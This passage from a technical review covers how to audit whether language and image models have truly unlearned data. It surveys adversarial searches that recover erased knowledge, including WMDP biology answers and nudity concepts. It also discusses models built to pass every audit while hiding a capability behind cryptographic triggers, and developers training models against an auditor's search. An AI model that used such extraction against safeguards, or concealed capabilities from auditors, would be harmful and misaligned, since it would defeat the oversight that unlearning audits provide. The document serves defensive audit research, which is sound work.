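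Typed prompts can also strongly influence short outputs. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), prompts of at most ten tokens could make the correct next word of a Wikipedia passage the model's top choice over 97% of the time. Each of the 75 most likely next tokens could be made the top choice at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely. If an auditor counts a single letter or word as a hit, prompts that produce a hit will be common in almost any model, regardless of what knowledge it retains.

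Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one makes such maps more informative. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made small changes to pictures that an image classifier was supposed to forget, looking for altered pictures that the unlearned classifier still recognized but a retrained one did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, they found such alterations for over 7% of the forgotten pictures, with changes of about 0.03 in size. Two separately retrained classifiers would also disagree about some altered pictures, so the 7% should be compared with their rate of disagreement.

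Hsu and colleagues also prove that such disagreement is inevitable in high dimensions. They use the fact that a large set on a high-dimensional sphere comes close to nearly every point on the sphere. For example, if a set covers half the surface of a sphere with radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one in a billion points on the surface are more than 0.1 away from the set.

"Inevitable" overstates the theorem, which assumes that the two classifiers disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Most possible inputs look like noise. The probability the theorem guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), where ε and δ measure how closely the unlearning method is certified to match retraining. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 0.003%. The 7% measured on real pictures is better evidence that residual knowledge can exist very close to a tested input.

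*REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) comes closest to mapping the input space of an unlearned language model. It measured how the model's loss changed when some tokens in a sentence were replaced with others that have similar embeddings. The loss was nearly flat around forgotten sentences and varied much more around retained and unseen ones. This difference appeared even where the losses on the original sentences overlapped, so testing only the original sentences would have missed it.

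Cohen and colleagues describe the flat areas as traces of residual memorization, but also as the profile of successfully forgotten data. The measurements show that unlearning changes the area around a sentence in a way that lets a classifier tell which sentences the developer targeted, but they don't show that the answer can be recovered. Flat areas may make recovery harder to find, since a search that rewords a forgotten question a little at a time gets hardly any signal about which rewordings help.

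An auditor could measure width more directly by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an input that works and recording when the model stops giving the answers to held-out questions. Repeating this on a reference model would show whether any recovery comes from the input alone.

### Recovery against search budget

Another way to judge whether a search has gone far enough is to plot what it recovers against the number of queries it has used. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), an attack tries to work out which prompts a developer made a model forget. Its accuracy rose from 0.33 with 100 queries to 0.89 with 200 and was close to 1 by about 300, so most of its 1,000-query budget was unnecessary.

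The same experiment shows that a larger budget can't always replace a better procedure. The attack first ranks its candidates, then runs the same number of extra queries on each of the top ones. On PISTOL, one of the test sets, the attack without this second step never exactly identified more than 75% of the forgotten items, and its results fluctuated as the budget grew.

Trying more candidates can even lead to less recovery. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite prompts for erased image concepts over several rounds. On a UCE model, the success rate was 63% with five rewrites per round, 95% with ten and 77% with 15. The paper attributes the drop to redundant or unfocused rewrites. The search with 15 rewrites must have missed some of the prompts tried with ten, since adding new prompts to the same set could not have reduced what it found. Variation between runs may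 also explain part of the drop. Auditors who want a meaningful curve of recovery against search size should keep the results of the smaller search when they extend it.

Prompt length also determines which inputs a search can consider. When Beerens and colleagues ran RECORD with prompts of 16, 32 and 64 tokens, Van Gogh's style returned in 26%, 40% and 64% of the ESD model's pictures, even though longer prompts meant far more possible inputs to search. For garbage trucks erased with AdvUnlearn, however, the success rate fell from 64% to 50% as the prompt grew from 16 to 64 tokens.

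An auditor may also have to choose between longer conversations and more fresh attempts. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), models tried to rediscover algorithms they had unlearned. The set of algorithms they recovered usually stopped growing after two to five rounds of self-correction. With 128 attempts, one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, reached its final total in the first round. More attempts seemed to leave more room for recovering new algorithms than more rounds did, perhaps because the first idea in an attempt largely determines where it ends. Recovering an algorithm doesn't prove that it was still stored in the weights, since a model that reasons well can work it out again.

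A flat curve is therefore evidence only about the search procedure that produced it. The curve can also be flat when the remaining answers are still reachable but rare. If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per try, 100 tries have only about a 1% chance of recovering the answer, so the question adds almost nothing to the curve.

### Why some model passes every list of tests

No finite list of tests can rule out a hidden capability in every possible model. For any list of inputs and any model that has the capability, one could build a second model that gives a properly retrained model's answers to the inputs on the list and the original model's answers to everything else. The second model would pass every test and still have the capability.

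Choosing each test in response to earlier answers doesn't avoid this. If the auditor follows a fixed rule, the retrained model's answers lead to one particular sequence of tests, and the second model can be built around that sequence. Randomly chosen tests are harder to prepare for, but Srivastava shows that they face a limit too. Suppose a hidden rule scatters triggers across the input space so thoroughly that any given input has a probability ε of being one. Until the auditor hits a trigger, the model behaves exactly like a safe one, and nothing in its answers shows where to look next. The probability that m different queries include a trigger is then at most

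m · ε

however cleverly the auditor chooses them. With ε at one in a million, 1,000 queries have at most a 0.1% chance of success.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that if a model can adapt to an audit and has enough capacity to fit almost any pattern of answers, no strategy works better than testing randomly chosen inputs.

Ordinary users hit scattered triggers as rarely as auditors do, which limits accidental harm. The triggers become dangerous if somebody knows where they are. Cryptography can make a trigger easy to use with a secret key but infeasible to find by searching without it.

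These arguments assume nothing about the model and let the auditor see only its answers. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* states its version of the limit for audits that only run the model forward and have no reference model. The paper leaves open what an auditor can certify with access to the weights, knowledge of how the developer trained the model, or a restricted set of unlearning methods. Fine-tuning, for example, indirectly checks inputs that nobody tested.

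Srivastava considers an auditor who can read the model's internal states with a probe, a detector for the hidden condition. The rarity of triggers in testing then no longer sets the limit, but the probe's accuracy does. If γ is the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, estimating the risk to within r with a failure probability of η takes at most

18 · log(12/η) / (γ² · r²)

samples from real use, and as many from testing. For γ = 0.8 and both r and η at 0.05, this is about 62,000 of each. The auditor also needs to know how accurate the probe is, which is hard to measure on a model that might be hiding something.

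Ordinary unlearning failures are much easier to find than the ones in these proofs. Methods such as gradient ascent and NPO use no knowledge of the auditor's tests, so there is no reason to expect the capability to survive on only a few inputs. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, a screen that reworded the forgotten facts detected remaining knowledge in 77% to 87% of the models unlearned by training directly on the facts' wording. One prefix tuned on six biology questions raised an RMU model's score on more than a thousand others. Many inputs expose failures like these, so a modest search with varied wording has a good chance of finding one.

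If developers know which search an auditor uses, they may train against it until it finds nothing. This case falls between an honest failure and a deliberately hidden trigger. Receler's adversarial training had a similar effect, though no one meant to hide anything. It made searches with optimized text less informative but did not protect against inverted noise. An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and drawing new ones for each audit.

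### What exact verification can bound

An auditor can't check every prompt, but for a given prompt they can strictly bound how likely the model is to give particular answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this without sampling. The program needs a rule for whether a complete response is acceptable. In an unlearning audit, the rule could reject any response that contains the forgotten answer.

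The program builds a tree of possible responses. Each branch adds one token, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model produces that text. The program repeats these steps:

1. Pick the most probable path that it has not yet settled.
2. If the response is complete, apply the rule and mark it acceptable or unacceptable.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add those branches.

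At any point, the probability P of an acceptable response lies between two values:

total probability of responses marked acceptable ≤ P ≤ 1 − total probability of responses marked unacceptable

Suppose the program has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.90 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.004. The remaining 0.096 belongs to unfinished paths. The chance that the model reveals the forgotten answer is therefore between 0.4% and 10%. These bounds on the model's output distribution are certain, so they need no confidence level, and further steps can only narrow them.

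Wadhwa and colleagues tested the program on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but they did not test it for unlearning. The closest task was privacy leakage, in which the rule rejected responses containing any of 3,294 email addresses from a public collection of company emails. Sampling complete responses gave similar verdicts on these prompts but needed 13 times as many model runs as the program. On two tasks with longer responses, the program took about two minutes per prompt.

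Random sampling can extend these results to a whole distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task from a stated distribution and counted those proven to have a more than 10% chance of an unacceptable response. For privacy, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the distribution was risky in this sense for every model. An auditor who hopes to clear a model would instead count the prompts proven safe. If the program proved all of 299 random prompts safe, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the program would fail to prove safety for at most 1% of the distribution.

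It is hard to prove a prompt safe when responses are long, because the probability is spread over a huge number of possible responses. In a toxicity test with continuations of up to 32 tokens, the average gap between the two limits was roughly 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the model. On a coding task, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, even though a prompt counted as safe if it produced unacceptable responses up to 10% of the time. Someone auditing unlearning might want to rule out leaks above 0.1%, which is realistic for answers such as a year or a postcode but not for a page of instructions.

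The guarantee holds only for the prompts the auditor checked, up to the chosen response length, and only if the rule recognizes every form of the forgotten answer. Wadhwa and colleagues note that other verifiers can prove statements about every input in a region, but these verifiers treat networks as deterministic and don't handle a language model's random, token-by-token output. Their program needs the model's next-token probabilities, so an outsider with only a chat window can't use it.

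It also assumes that tokens are sampled in the standard way, each in proportion to its probability. The model that had unlearned made-up postcodes would probably do well under that assumption, even though always picking the least likely character could recover most of the postcodes.

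## Whether different kinds of search find different things

When a search stops finding anything new, an auditor can run it again or switch to another kind. The case for switching rests on the hypothesis that repetition leads back to the same weak spot in the unlearning, while a different method reaches others. Auditors can vary a search in four ways, and the hypothesis may hold for some of them and not others:

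- They can start the same program from different prompts or random seeds.
- They can collect many successful prompts that differ from one another.
- They can use different search algorithms, such as a gradient search and a language model that rewrites questions.
- They can change the questions or the form of the answer, for example by asking for a sentence instead of a letter.

Many searches can't test the hypothesis because they end at the first success. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) built a version of GCG that starts from a random suffix and stops once a language model detects a Harry Potter reference in the reply. A success shows that something remains, but not whether another start would have led to the same fact. A direct test would compare two runs of one search with one run each of two different searches, using the same total number of queries, and count the different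 facts each pair recovered. No one seems to have published that test for an unlearned model.

### Rewriting a question or repeating it

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, came closest, by comparing rewritten questions with repeated ones. In their search, one language model writes variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge model scores how much of the forgotten answer each reply reveals. The program keeps the best variants, rewrites them and continues for up to five rounds, or 4,220 prompts. For comparison, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and sampled 1,000 replies. In both cases, one revealing reply was enough for a question to count as recovered. These are the results for a small Llama model and 400 TOFU questions:

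| Unlearning method | Asked once | 1,000 samples | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% |
| Refusal training with preference pairs | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| AltPO (trains toward plausible alternative answers) | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

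Repetition alone recovered less than 5% of the answers for four of the seven methods, but 45% for SimNPO. The rewriting search had up to four times as many tries, but that probably doesn't explain most of its lead. Doubling the samples from 500 to 1,000 added at most one percentage point for six methods and four points for SimNPO. So with two more doublings, repetition would still have recovered far fewer answers than rewriting on most of the models, though it might have closed about half the gap on SimNPO.

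A bigger problem is that the rewriting model could see the correct answer and sometimes revealed it, despite instructions not to. In one search that Rybak and colleagues trace step by step, the original question asks where a fictional author grew up, and the rewritten question includes the name of the city. The unlearned model had already named the city when asked plainly, but the judge scored that reply only 0.2 out of 1.

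For multiple-choice questions, the rewriting model was told to argue against the strongest wrong option and to add keywords unique to the right one, so its rewrites could hint at the answer. With these instructions, the search succeeded on 93 of 100 WMDP biology questions for a refusal-trained model, compared with 66 for repeated sampling. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the hints might also help a model that never learned the material, and Rybak and colleagues don't report results for such a model.

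More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, a question that the model knows nothing about has a 10% chance of at least one false hit in 1,000 tries and a 34% chance in 4,220. Rybak and colleagues checked a set of replies by hand and found no false hits among those with the highest scores, but found one elsewhere. The correct answer to one TOFU question is that nobody knows whether the author is writing a new book. The unlearned model invented a title, and the judge counted this as a leak. Repetition produced this false hit and the rewriting search got no hit on the question, so comparing their results would wrongly suggest that repetition had recovered a fact that rewriting could not.

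### Eight ways of asking

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) varied the framing of the question. It tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct models that had unlearned two TOFU authors, using eight suites of 40 questions each. The SimNPO model had a near-perfect forget quality of 0.999, but the suites still succeeded 74.7% of the time on average, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

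| Suite | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Fake system instructions | 85% | 87.5% |
| Appeals to authority | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Role-play | 80% | 87.5% |
| Direct question | 80% | 82.5% |
| Hypothetical scenario | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Text to complete | 77.5% | 95% |
| Structured reasoning | 65% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 50% | 70% |

For SimNPO, the spread from 50% to 85% comes mostly from the two weakest suites. The other six each succeeded on 31 to 34 of the 40 questions, too close to rank. The best suite failed on only six questions, and Gupta and colleagues don't report whether any of the other seven suites succeeded on those. Asking directly already worked 80% of the time. If these scores are right, using different kinds of search could have added little here.

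The scores are probably too high, because any reply that the judge rated above 0.2 out of 1 counted as a success. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, two of the seven that the judge had flagged as leaks gave wrong answers. One said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, and the judge gave it 0.74, though the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The researchers picked the ten replies to cover different cases, so two in seven isn't an estimate of the error rate. Still, a model that never learned about the authors could make up answers like these, and Gupta and colleagues give no success rate for such a model on the eight suites.

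The eight suites are also better described as starting points for one search than as separate algorithms, because the same program rewrote each failed prompt and tried again. After rewriting, a prompt could stop matching its suite's label. The published example from the multiple-choice suite, for instance, contains no options.

Translating the questions into seven languages found much less, with 33 hits in 1,116 tries (3%). The low rate may be due to the scoring rather than to translation being a poor way to search, because a reply counted as a hit only if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Hindi would have scored zero. The hit rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which is roughly what this scoring would produce.

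Which facts leaked seemed to depend on how the model had unlearned them. Gupta and colleagues compared the judge's scores for the same question and suite across models treated with different methods, and found correlations from −0.02 to 0.29. Some of this disagreement may be noise from the judge, but an auditor who tests one model only on the questions that exposed leaks in another could miss some.

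### Training a program to write prompts

Kolton, Marzol and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the search for erased image concepts. In *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes prompts and receives a reward for each one:

R(y) = average over steps t of ( ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖² )

Here y is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt, and z_t is a picture of the erased concept with known noise ε added. The reward is high if the prompt helps the erased model predict that noise. One version of the program trains a separate prompt writer for each picture, and another trains a single writer on all the pictures.

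The shared writer is meant to produce "diverse prompt ensembles", but its reward scores each prompt by how well it works, regardless of how much it resembles the others, and Kolton and colleagues don't measure how varied the prompts are. The experiment is more informative about differences between algorithms. On eight models that had unlearned nudity, the shared writer did better than the older program UnlearnDiffAtk on two, ESD (96% against 73%) and AdvUnlearn (85% against 22%). It did worse on the other six, including UCE (50% against 80%). An auditor with only one of these programs would have badly underestimated the risk for at least one model.

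But the version with a separate writer for each picture beat both programs on all eight models, so one strong search may have been enough. That version could try up to 8,000 prompts per picture. The comparison doesn't control for the number of tries, because Kolton and colleagues took the older program's results from other papers and counted their own attack as successful if any of several prompts worked. They also didn't test a model that had never learned the concept. On AdvUnlearn, an ordinary prompt for a parachute already worked 14% of the time, so extra tries alone could produce many of the successes.

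*Erased but Exploitable* uses a better scoring method. It uses one nudity detector to improve prompts during the search and a different one to decide whether the final pictures count as hits. This makes it harder for the search to succeed by exploiting a detector's mistakes. The reported average of 32.1 queries includes failed searches, each counted at the full limit of 100.

Loose scoring can make a comparison between searches unreliable even when their budgets are equal. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attempts succeed, only about 14% of the replies such a scorer flags are real successes. Two searches could then seem to find different things mainly because the scorer made different mistakes on each.

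### Results that rise and fall together

Che and colleagues provide the best evidence that many methods are unnecessary. Their input attacks mostly succeeded and failed on the same models, and three components accounted for most of the variation in their attack results. A few well-chosen attacks may therefore be enough to rank models by vulnerability.

One kind of search may not find every fact that a model still knows, even if its totals correlate with those of another search, because the two may recover different facts. Suppose one search always recovers the first half of a model's remaining facts and another always recovers the second half. Their totals would correlate perfectly across models, although they would never recover the same fact. In the Harry Potter experiment, adding sampling to soft prompts recovered four more answers, though some of the gain may have come from the extra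 tries.

The correlation also may not hold when a developer has trained a model against one kind of search, which may be why UnlearnDiffAtk did so poorly on AdvUnlearn. An auditor who suspects such training has more reason to try an unrelated algorithm than to rerun the same one with more random seeds.

### Estimating what both searches missed

If two searches each produce a list of recovered facts, the overlap between the lists can indicate how many facts both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects reviewers overlooked.

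Suppose one search recovers 30 facts, another recovers 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 36. The second search found 18 of the 30 facts on the first list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the recoverable facts, then its 24 facts are 60% of 40. In general, with n₁ and n₂ facts on the lists and m on both,

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m = 30 · 24 / 18 = 40

so about four recoverable facts are still missing. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a version that corrects for small counts, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 39.8 here. Chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 36 to 45.

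The calculation assumes that a fact on the first list is no easier for the second search than any other recoverable fact. This is rarely true, because some facts are hard for every method. Suppose that 60 facts are actually recoverable, of which 20 are easy and 40 are hard. Each search finds 90% of the easy ones. The first finds 30% of the hard ones and the second finds 15%. On average, the results are:

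| Facts | Total | First search | Second search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Hard | 40 | 12 | 6 | 1.8 |
| All | 60 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

The bottom row matches the earlier example, so the auditor would again estimate 40 recoverable facts. But the searches have missed 24 facts, not four. If there were another 100 facts that neither search could reach, the counts and the estimate would stay the same.

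Other problems push the estimate up. If one search works on questions about names and the other on questions about dates, their lists overlap less than chance would predict. False hits can have the same effect. If four of the 24 facts on the second list were judging errors that the first search didn't share, the correct estimate would be 30 · 20 / 18 ≈ 33 instead of 40.

An auditor can add a third search and use a statistical model that allows for dependence between pairs of searches. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that the estimated total still depends on an assumption the auditor cannot test with the data. Capture-recapture is most useful when the overlap is small, because the searches have then likely missed many facts, unless they specialize in different kinds of facts or return false hits. A large overlap is weak evidence that the search is complete,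 since two similar methods would find many of the same facts even if both missed others.

### The rate of new discoveries

A related estimate needs only one search. It comes from research on fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to look for bugs. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme treated this as sampling species in a habitat and borrowed the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed during his wartime codebreaking. For an unlearning audit with n randomly drawn prompts, it would be

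chance that the next prompt recovers a new fact ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of facts that exactly one prompt recovered. To see why, remove one of the n prompts at random. If each prompt recovers at most one fact, the chance that the removed prompt had found something the others missed is exactly f₁/n. With 2,000 prompts and six facts recovered once, the estimate is 0.3%.

The estimate may be much more accurate than its guaranteed error limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general limit, which at 95% confidence works out to about 11 percentage points for 2,000 samples and 1.6 points for 100,000. A low rate, like a flat recovery curve, also doesn't rule out many rare facts. A thousand facts that each have a one-in-a-million chance per prompt would add only 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

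*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) extends the method to estimate how many more items a language model would reveal if sampling continued for t times as long. It then divides the number of items already seen by the estimated total. This ratio falls as t grows, so an auditor who reports the ratio has to report t as well.

A single prompt may reveal several facts at once, for example by getting the model to write an author's biography. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, deal with the same problem in software, where one run can reach a thousand new pieces of code. In their example of 100 runs, 1,021 pieces of code were each reached by exactly one run, and dividing 1,021 by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the runs that reached at least one such piece, which gives three runs out of 100, or 3%. On real programs, this reduced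 the median error by four fifths.

If an audit has recovered nothing, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, even if the auditor has tried only a few prompts. Fuzzing researchers avoid this problem by counting newly reached code as well as bugs, since the chance of finding a new bug can't exceed the chance of finding anything new. Language models have no obvious equivalent of newly reached code, because most prompts run through the same weights. An auditor could sort replies into kinds and count the kinds that appeared once, but the result would depend on how finely the replies were sorted.

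The method also assumes that the search doesn't learn as it goes. Gradient searches and the rewriting search in *REBEL* do learn, so their chance of success can rise over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that simple estimators substantially understate the risk for fuzzers that learn from feedback. An engineer who relied on them might need to run a test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. One remedy in an unlearning audit is to treat each complete search from a fresh random start as one sample, though this leaves far fewer samples.

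*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. The estimate can still help an auditor decide when to change methods. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues describe a rule that ends a run when discoveries fall below a set rate, such as ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. Lee and Böhme suggest that testers could then use their remaining resources to try different starting inputs, settings or techniques.

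### Dividing a budget between broad and focused search

An auditor with a fixed number of queries has to decide how many to use to search widely and how many to use to follow up promising results. The search in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* works out what a model has forgotten by checking which names and question templates trigger unusual refusals. It uses at most 20% of its queries for a broad first pass, at least 70% for an adaptive search, and 10% to confirm the leading candidates.

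In the adaptive phase, the program keeps a probability distribution for how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is. At every step it draws a random value from each distribution and combines the name and the template with the highest draws. Promising candidates get most of the queries, but uncertain ones still get some. The paper compares this with other strategies on PISTOL, a set of facts about pairs of entities, and on TOFU. Apart from the exhaustive search, every strategy had 1,000 queries on PISTOL and 5,000 on TOFU:

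| Strategy | Correct on PISTOL | Correct on TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 30% | 19% |
| Always the current best candidate | 30% | 33% |
| Best average score plus a bonus for rarely tried candidates | 85% | 88% |
| Split between broad, adaptive and confirming queries | 100% | 100% |
| Every combination (18,216 queries on PISTOL) | 89% | not feasible |

On PISTOL, focusing too early was as bad as not focusing at all. The strategy that always pursued the current best candidate tested the correct pair in 85% of runs but ranked it first in only 30%, because it kept testing other pairs that the model also refused to discuss. Trying every combination took 18 times as many queries as the split search and still made more mistakes, because it didn't retest the strongest candidates to tell them apart.

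On TOFU, the split may not explain the last 12 points, because the program had also condensed 3,606 question templates into 74 standard ones. Without this step its accuracy was 88%, the same as the strategy with the bonus. Better questions therefore mattered as much as a better division of the budget. These searches also looked for what a model had forgotten. That is easier to find than the answers themselves, because every refusal gives the program a clue.

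The nearest evidence on recovering answers comes from Rybak and colleagues, who tried three search schedules on a SimNPO model with 200 TOFU questions. A broad search, with few rounds and many variants, recovered 47.5% of the answers. A balanced search recovered 42%, and a focused one, with many rounds and few variants, recovered 51%. The broad and focused results differ by only seven questions, and the schedules used different amounts of computation. Most successes came in the early rounds. For their main experiments, the researchers used 1,500 of the 4,220 prompts in the first round and the rest to refine the best ones.

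Refining prompts works only if the judge scores some higher than others. If a broad pass over a fully suppressed fact returns only identical refusals, the program has no basis for choosing which prompts to refine, and the auditor would do better to use the remaining queries on a different algorithm.

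## Reporting the risk that remains after a search

Suppose 299 independent trials of a search all fail to recover anything from an unlearned model. The auditor can then report with 95% confidence that each trial has at most a 1% chance of success. But if the rate were 1%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once.

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 299 trials can't show that. To keep the chance of any success in B attempts at or below r, with confidence 1 − α, the auditor needs this many clean trials:

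n = B · ln(1/α) / ln(1/(1 − r))

With α and r both at 5%, the claim needs about 58 clean trials for each attempt it covers. Covering 10,000 attempts takes about 584,000 clean trials. The original 299 trials cover five attempts.

This formula uses the highest success rate consistent with the record. An auditor could instead assume that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the trials. The chance of at least one success in the next B attempts is then B/(n + B + 1), where n is the number of clean trials. After 299 clean trials, that chance is 77% for 1,000 attempts. Reducing it to 5% for 10,000 attempts still takes about 190,000 clean trials. Other starting assumptions give different answers, so a report that uses this method has to state which one it made.

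### Attempts, facts and campaigns

Residual risk is the chance, under stated conditions, that someone can still bring out the capability after a search has found nothing. It can refer to a single attempt, several attempts to extract one fact, or a campaign in which an attacker tries to extract any fact they can.

The risk per attempt, the risk per fact and the risk of recovering any fact at all can differ enormously for the same model. If 500 unlearned facts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out per try, and an attacker makes 100 independent tries at each, the risk is 0.01% per attempt and about 1% per fact. The attacker can expect to recover about five facts and has a 99.3% chance of recovering at least one.

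An average success rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across the facts. If the average for 100 facts is 1%, each may have a rate of 1%, or one may come out on every try and the other 99 never. After 1,000 tries at each fact, the attacker has nearly all of them in the first case and one in the second. The first case is worse if doing harm requires most of the facts. But if each fact is a different person's address, the second case still exposes one person's address on every try. A privacy report should therefore give the highest success rates for individual facts as well as the average. When the forget set is a finite list, the auditor can often test every item on it, which removes the uncertainty from sampling the facts.

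### Bounds on sampled answers

Even a single fixed prompt has a leak rate, because a model's sampled answers vary. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample n answers to a prompt and count the number S that leak the forgotten information. They then bound the true rate p with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for yes-or-no outcomes:

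p ≤ the (1 − α) quantile of the Beta(S + 1, n − S) distribution

If S is zero, this bound is the same as the one for restarts with no hits, but it also works when there are a few hits. With 1,024 sampled answers, the 95% upper limit is 0.29% if none leak and about 0.76% if three do.

Some leaks are partial, and a scorer may rate each answer from 0 to 1. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that an answer scores above x by the share of sampled answers above x plus

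√(ln(1/α) / 2n)

This holds for every x at once, but it takes far more samples than a yes-or-no test. With 1,024 answers, the added term is 3.8 percentage points, 13 times the yes-or-no bound for a clean record. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million answers, compared with about 3,000 for a yes-or-no test. An auditor who can define a leak precisely before testing can therefore get a much tighter bound from the same number of samples.

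Scholten and colleagues applied the yes-or-no bound to the Who's Harry Potter model. The upper limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions, although the model seemed to have forgotten the answers when it always chose the most likely token. A high upper limit doesn't prove a leak, because 28 samples with no leaks would also leave it above 10% at 95% confidence. Reports should therefore include the number of hits alongside the upper limit.

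The bounds assume independent samples and a scorer that makes no mistakes. They apply only to the sampling settings used and the prompts tested. Scholten and colleagues name the restriction to tested prompts as their main limitation. Reisizadeh and colleagues varied two sampling settings, temperature and top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with more tries when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it rose clearly when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. A company can fix these settings for a chat service, but anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

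They also measured how often at least one of k answers implied the correct one, according to an automatic judge. These are their results for a small Llama model with both settings at 1:

| Model | 1 try | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
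| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet the judge credited it with 62% of the answers after 128 tries. A pass limit of 10%, for example, would fail the one model that certainly lacks the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, samples answers during unlearning and adds to the forget set any that leak. It would pass that limit, but it doesn't behave like the retrained model. LoUK looks better than BLUR-NPO after one try and worse after 128, so a report that gives results for only one number of tries can also rank two methods in the wrong order.

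### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

Auditors can rarely make as many attempts as an attacker might, so they may want to predict the results of a long campaign from a short one. They will underestimate the risk if they estimate each fact's success rate from, say, 100 tries and use those rates to calculate what 10,000 tries would recover. Any fact with no hits in the first 100 tries gets an estimated rate of zero, so the calculation predicts that it will never be recovered.

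Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better method (this is not the Feng team that proposed injection budgets). They assume that each question has its own success rate per try and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. They estimate a and b from the number of hits on each question. For large N,

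share recovered in N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. After N tries, the questions still unanswered are mostly those with success rates below about 1/N, and a determines how quickly they run out. A larger a means faster growth, although one sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.

Under this formula, every question eventually yields an answer, which is a poor assumption for unlearning because some facts may really be gone. Feng and colleagues allow for this by giving a share π of the questions a success rate of exactly zero. They then multiply the formula by 1 − π, so recovery levels off at that value.

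Two made-up models show how much this matters. In the first, no facts are gone, a is 0.1 and b is 12. In the second, three quarters of the facts are gone, and for the remaining quarter, a is 0.5 and b is 4.2.

| Tries per fact | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 24.5% |

An auditor who knew only the result after 100 tries couldn't tell the models apart, even though one would go on to reveal twice as many facts as the other. The results after ten tries help to distinguish them, so a report should include the whole curve. Even with the whole curve, an auditor can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a billion, so π remains partly an assumption.

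The risk also depends on how the attacker divides their tries among facts. With the first model, 100 tries at one randomly chosen fact have a 20% chance of at least one success. The chance rises to 56% if the attacker picks a new fact at random for each try, because they no longer use all 100 tries on a fact that the model hardly ever outputs.

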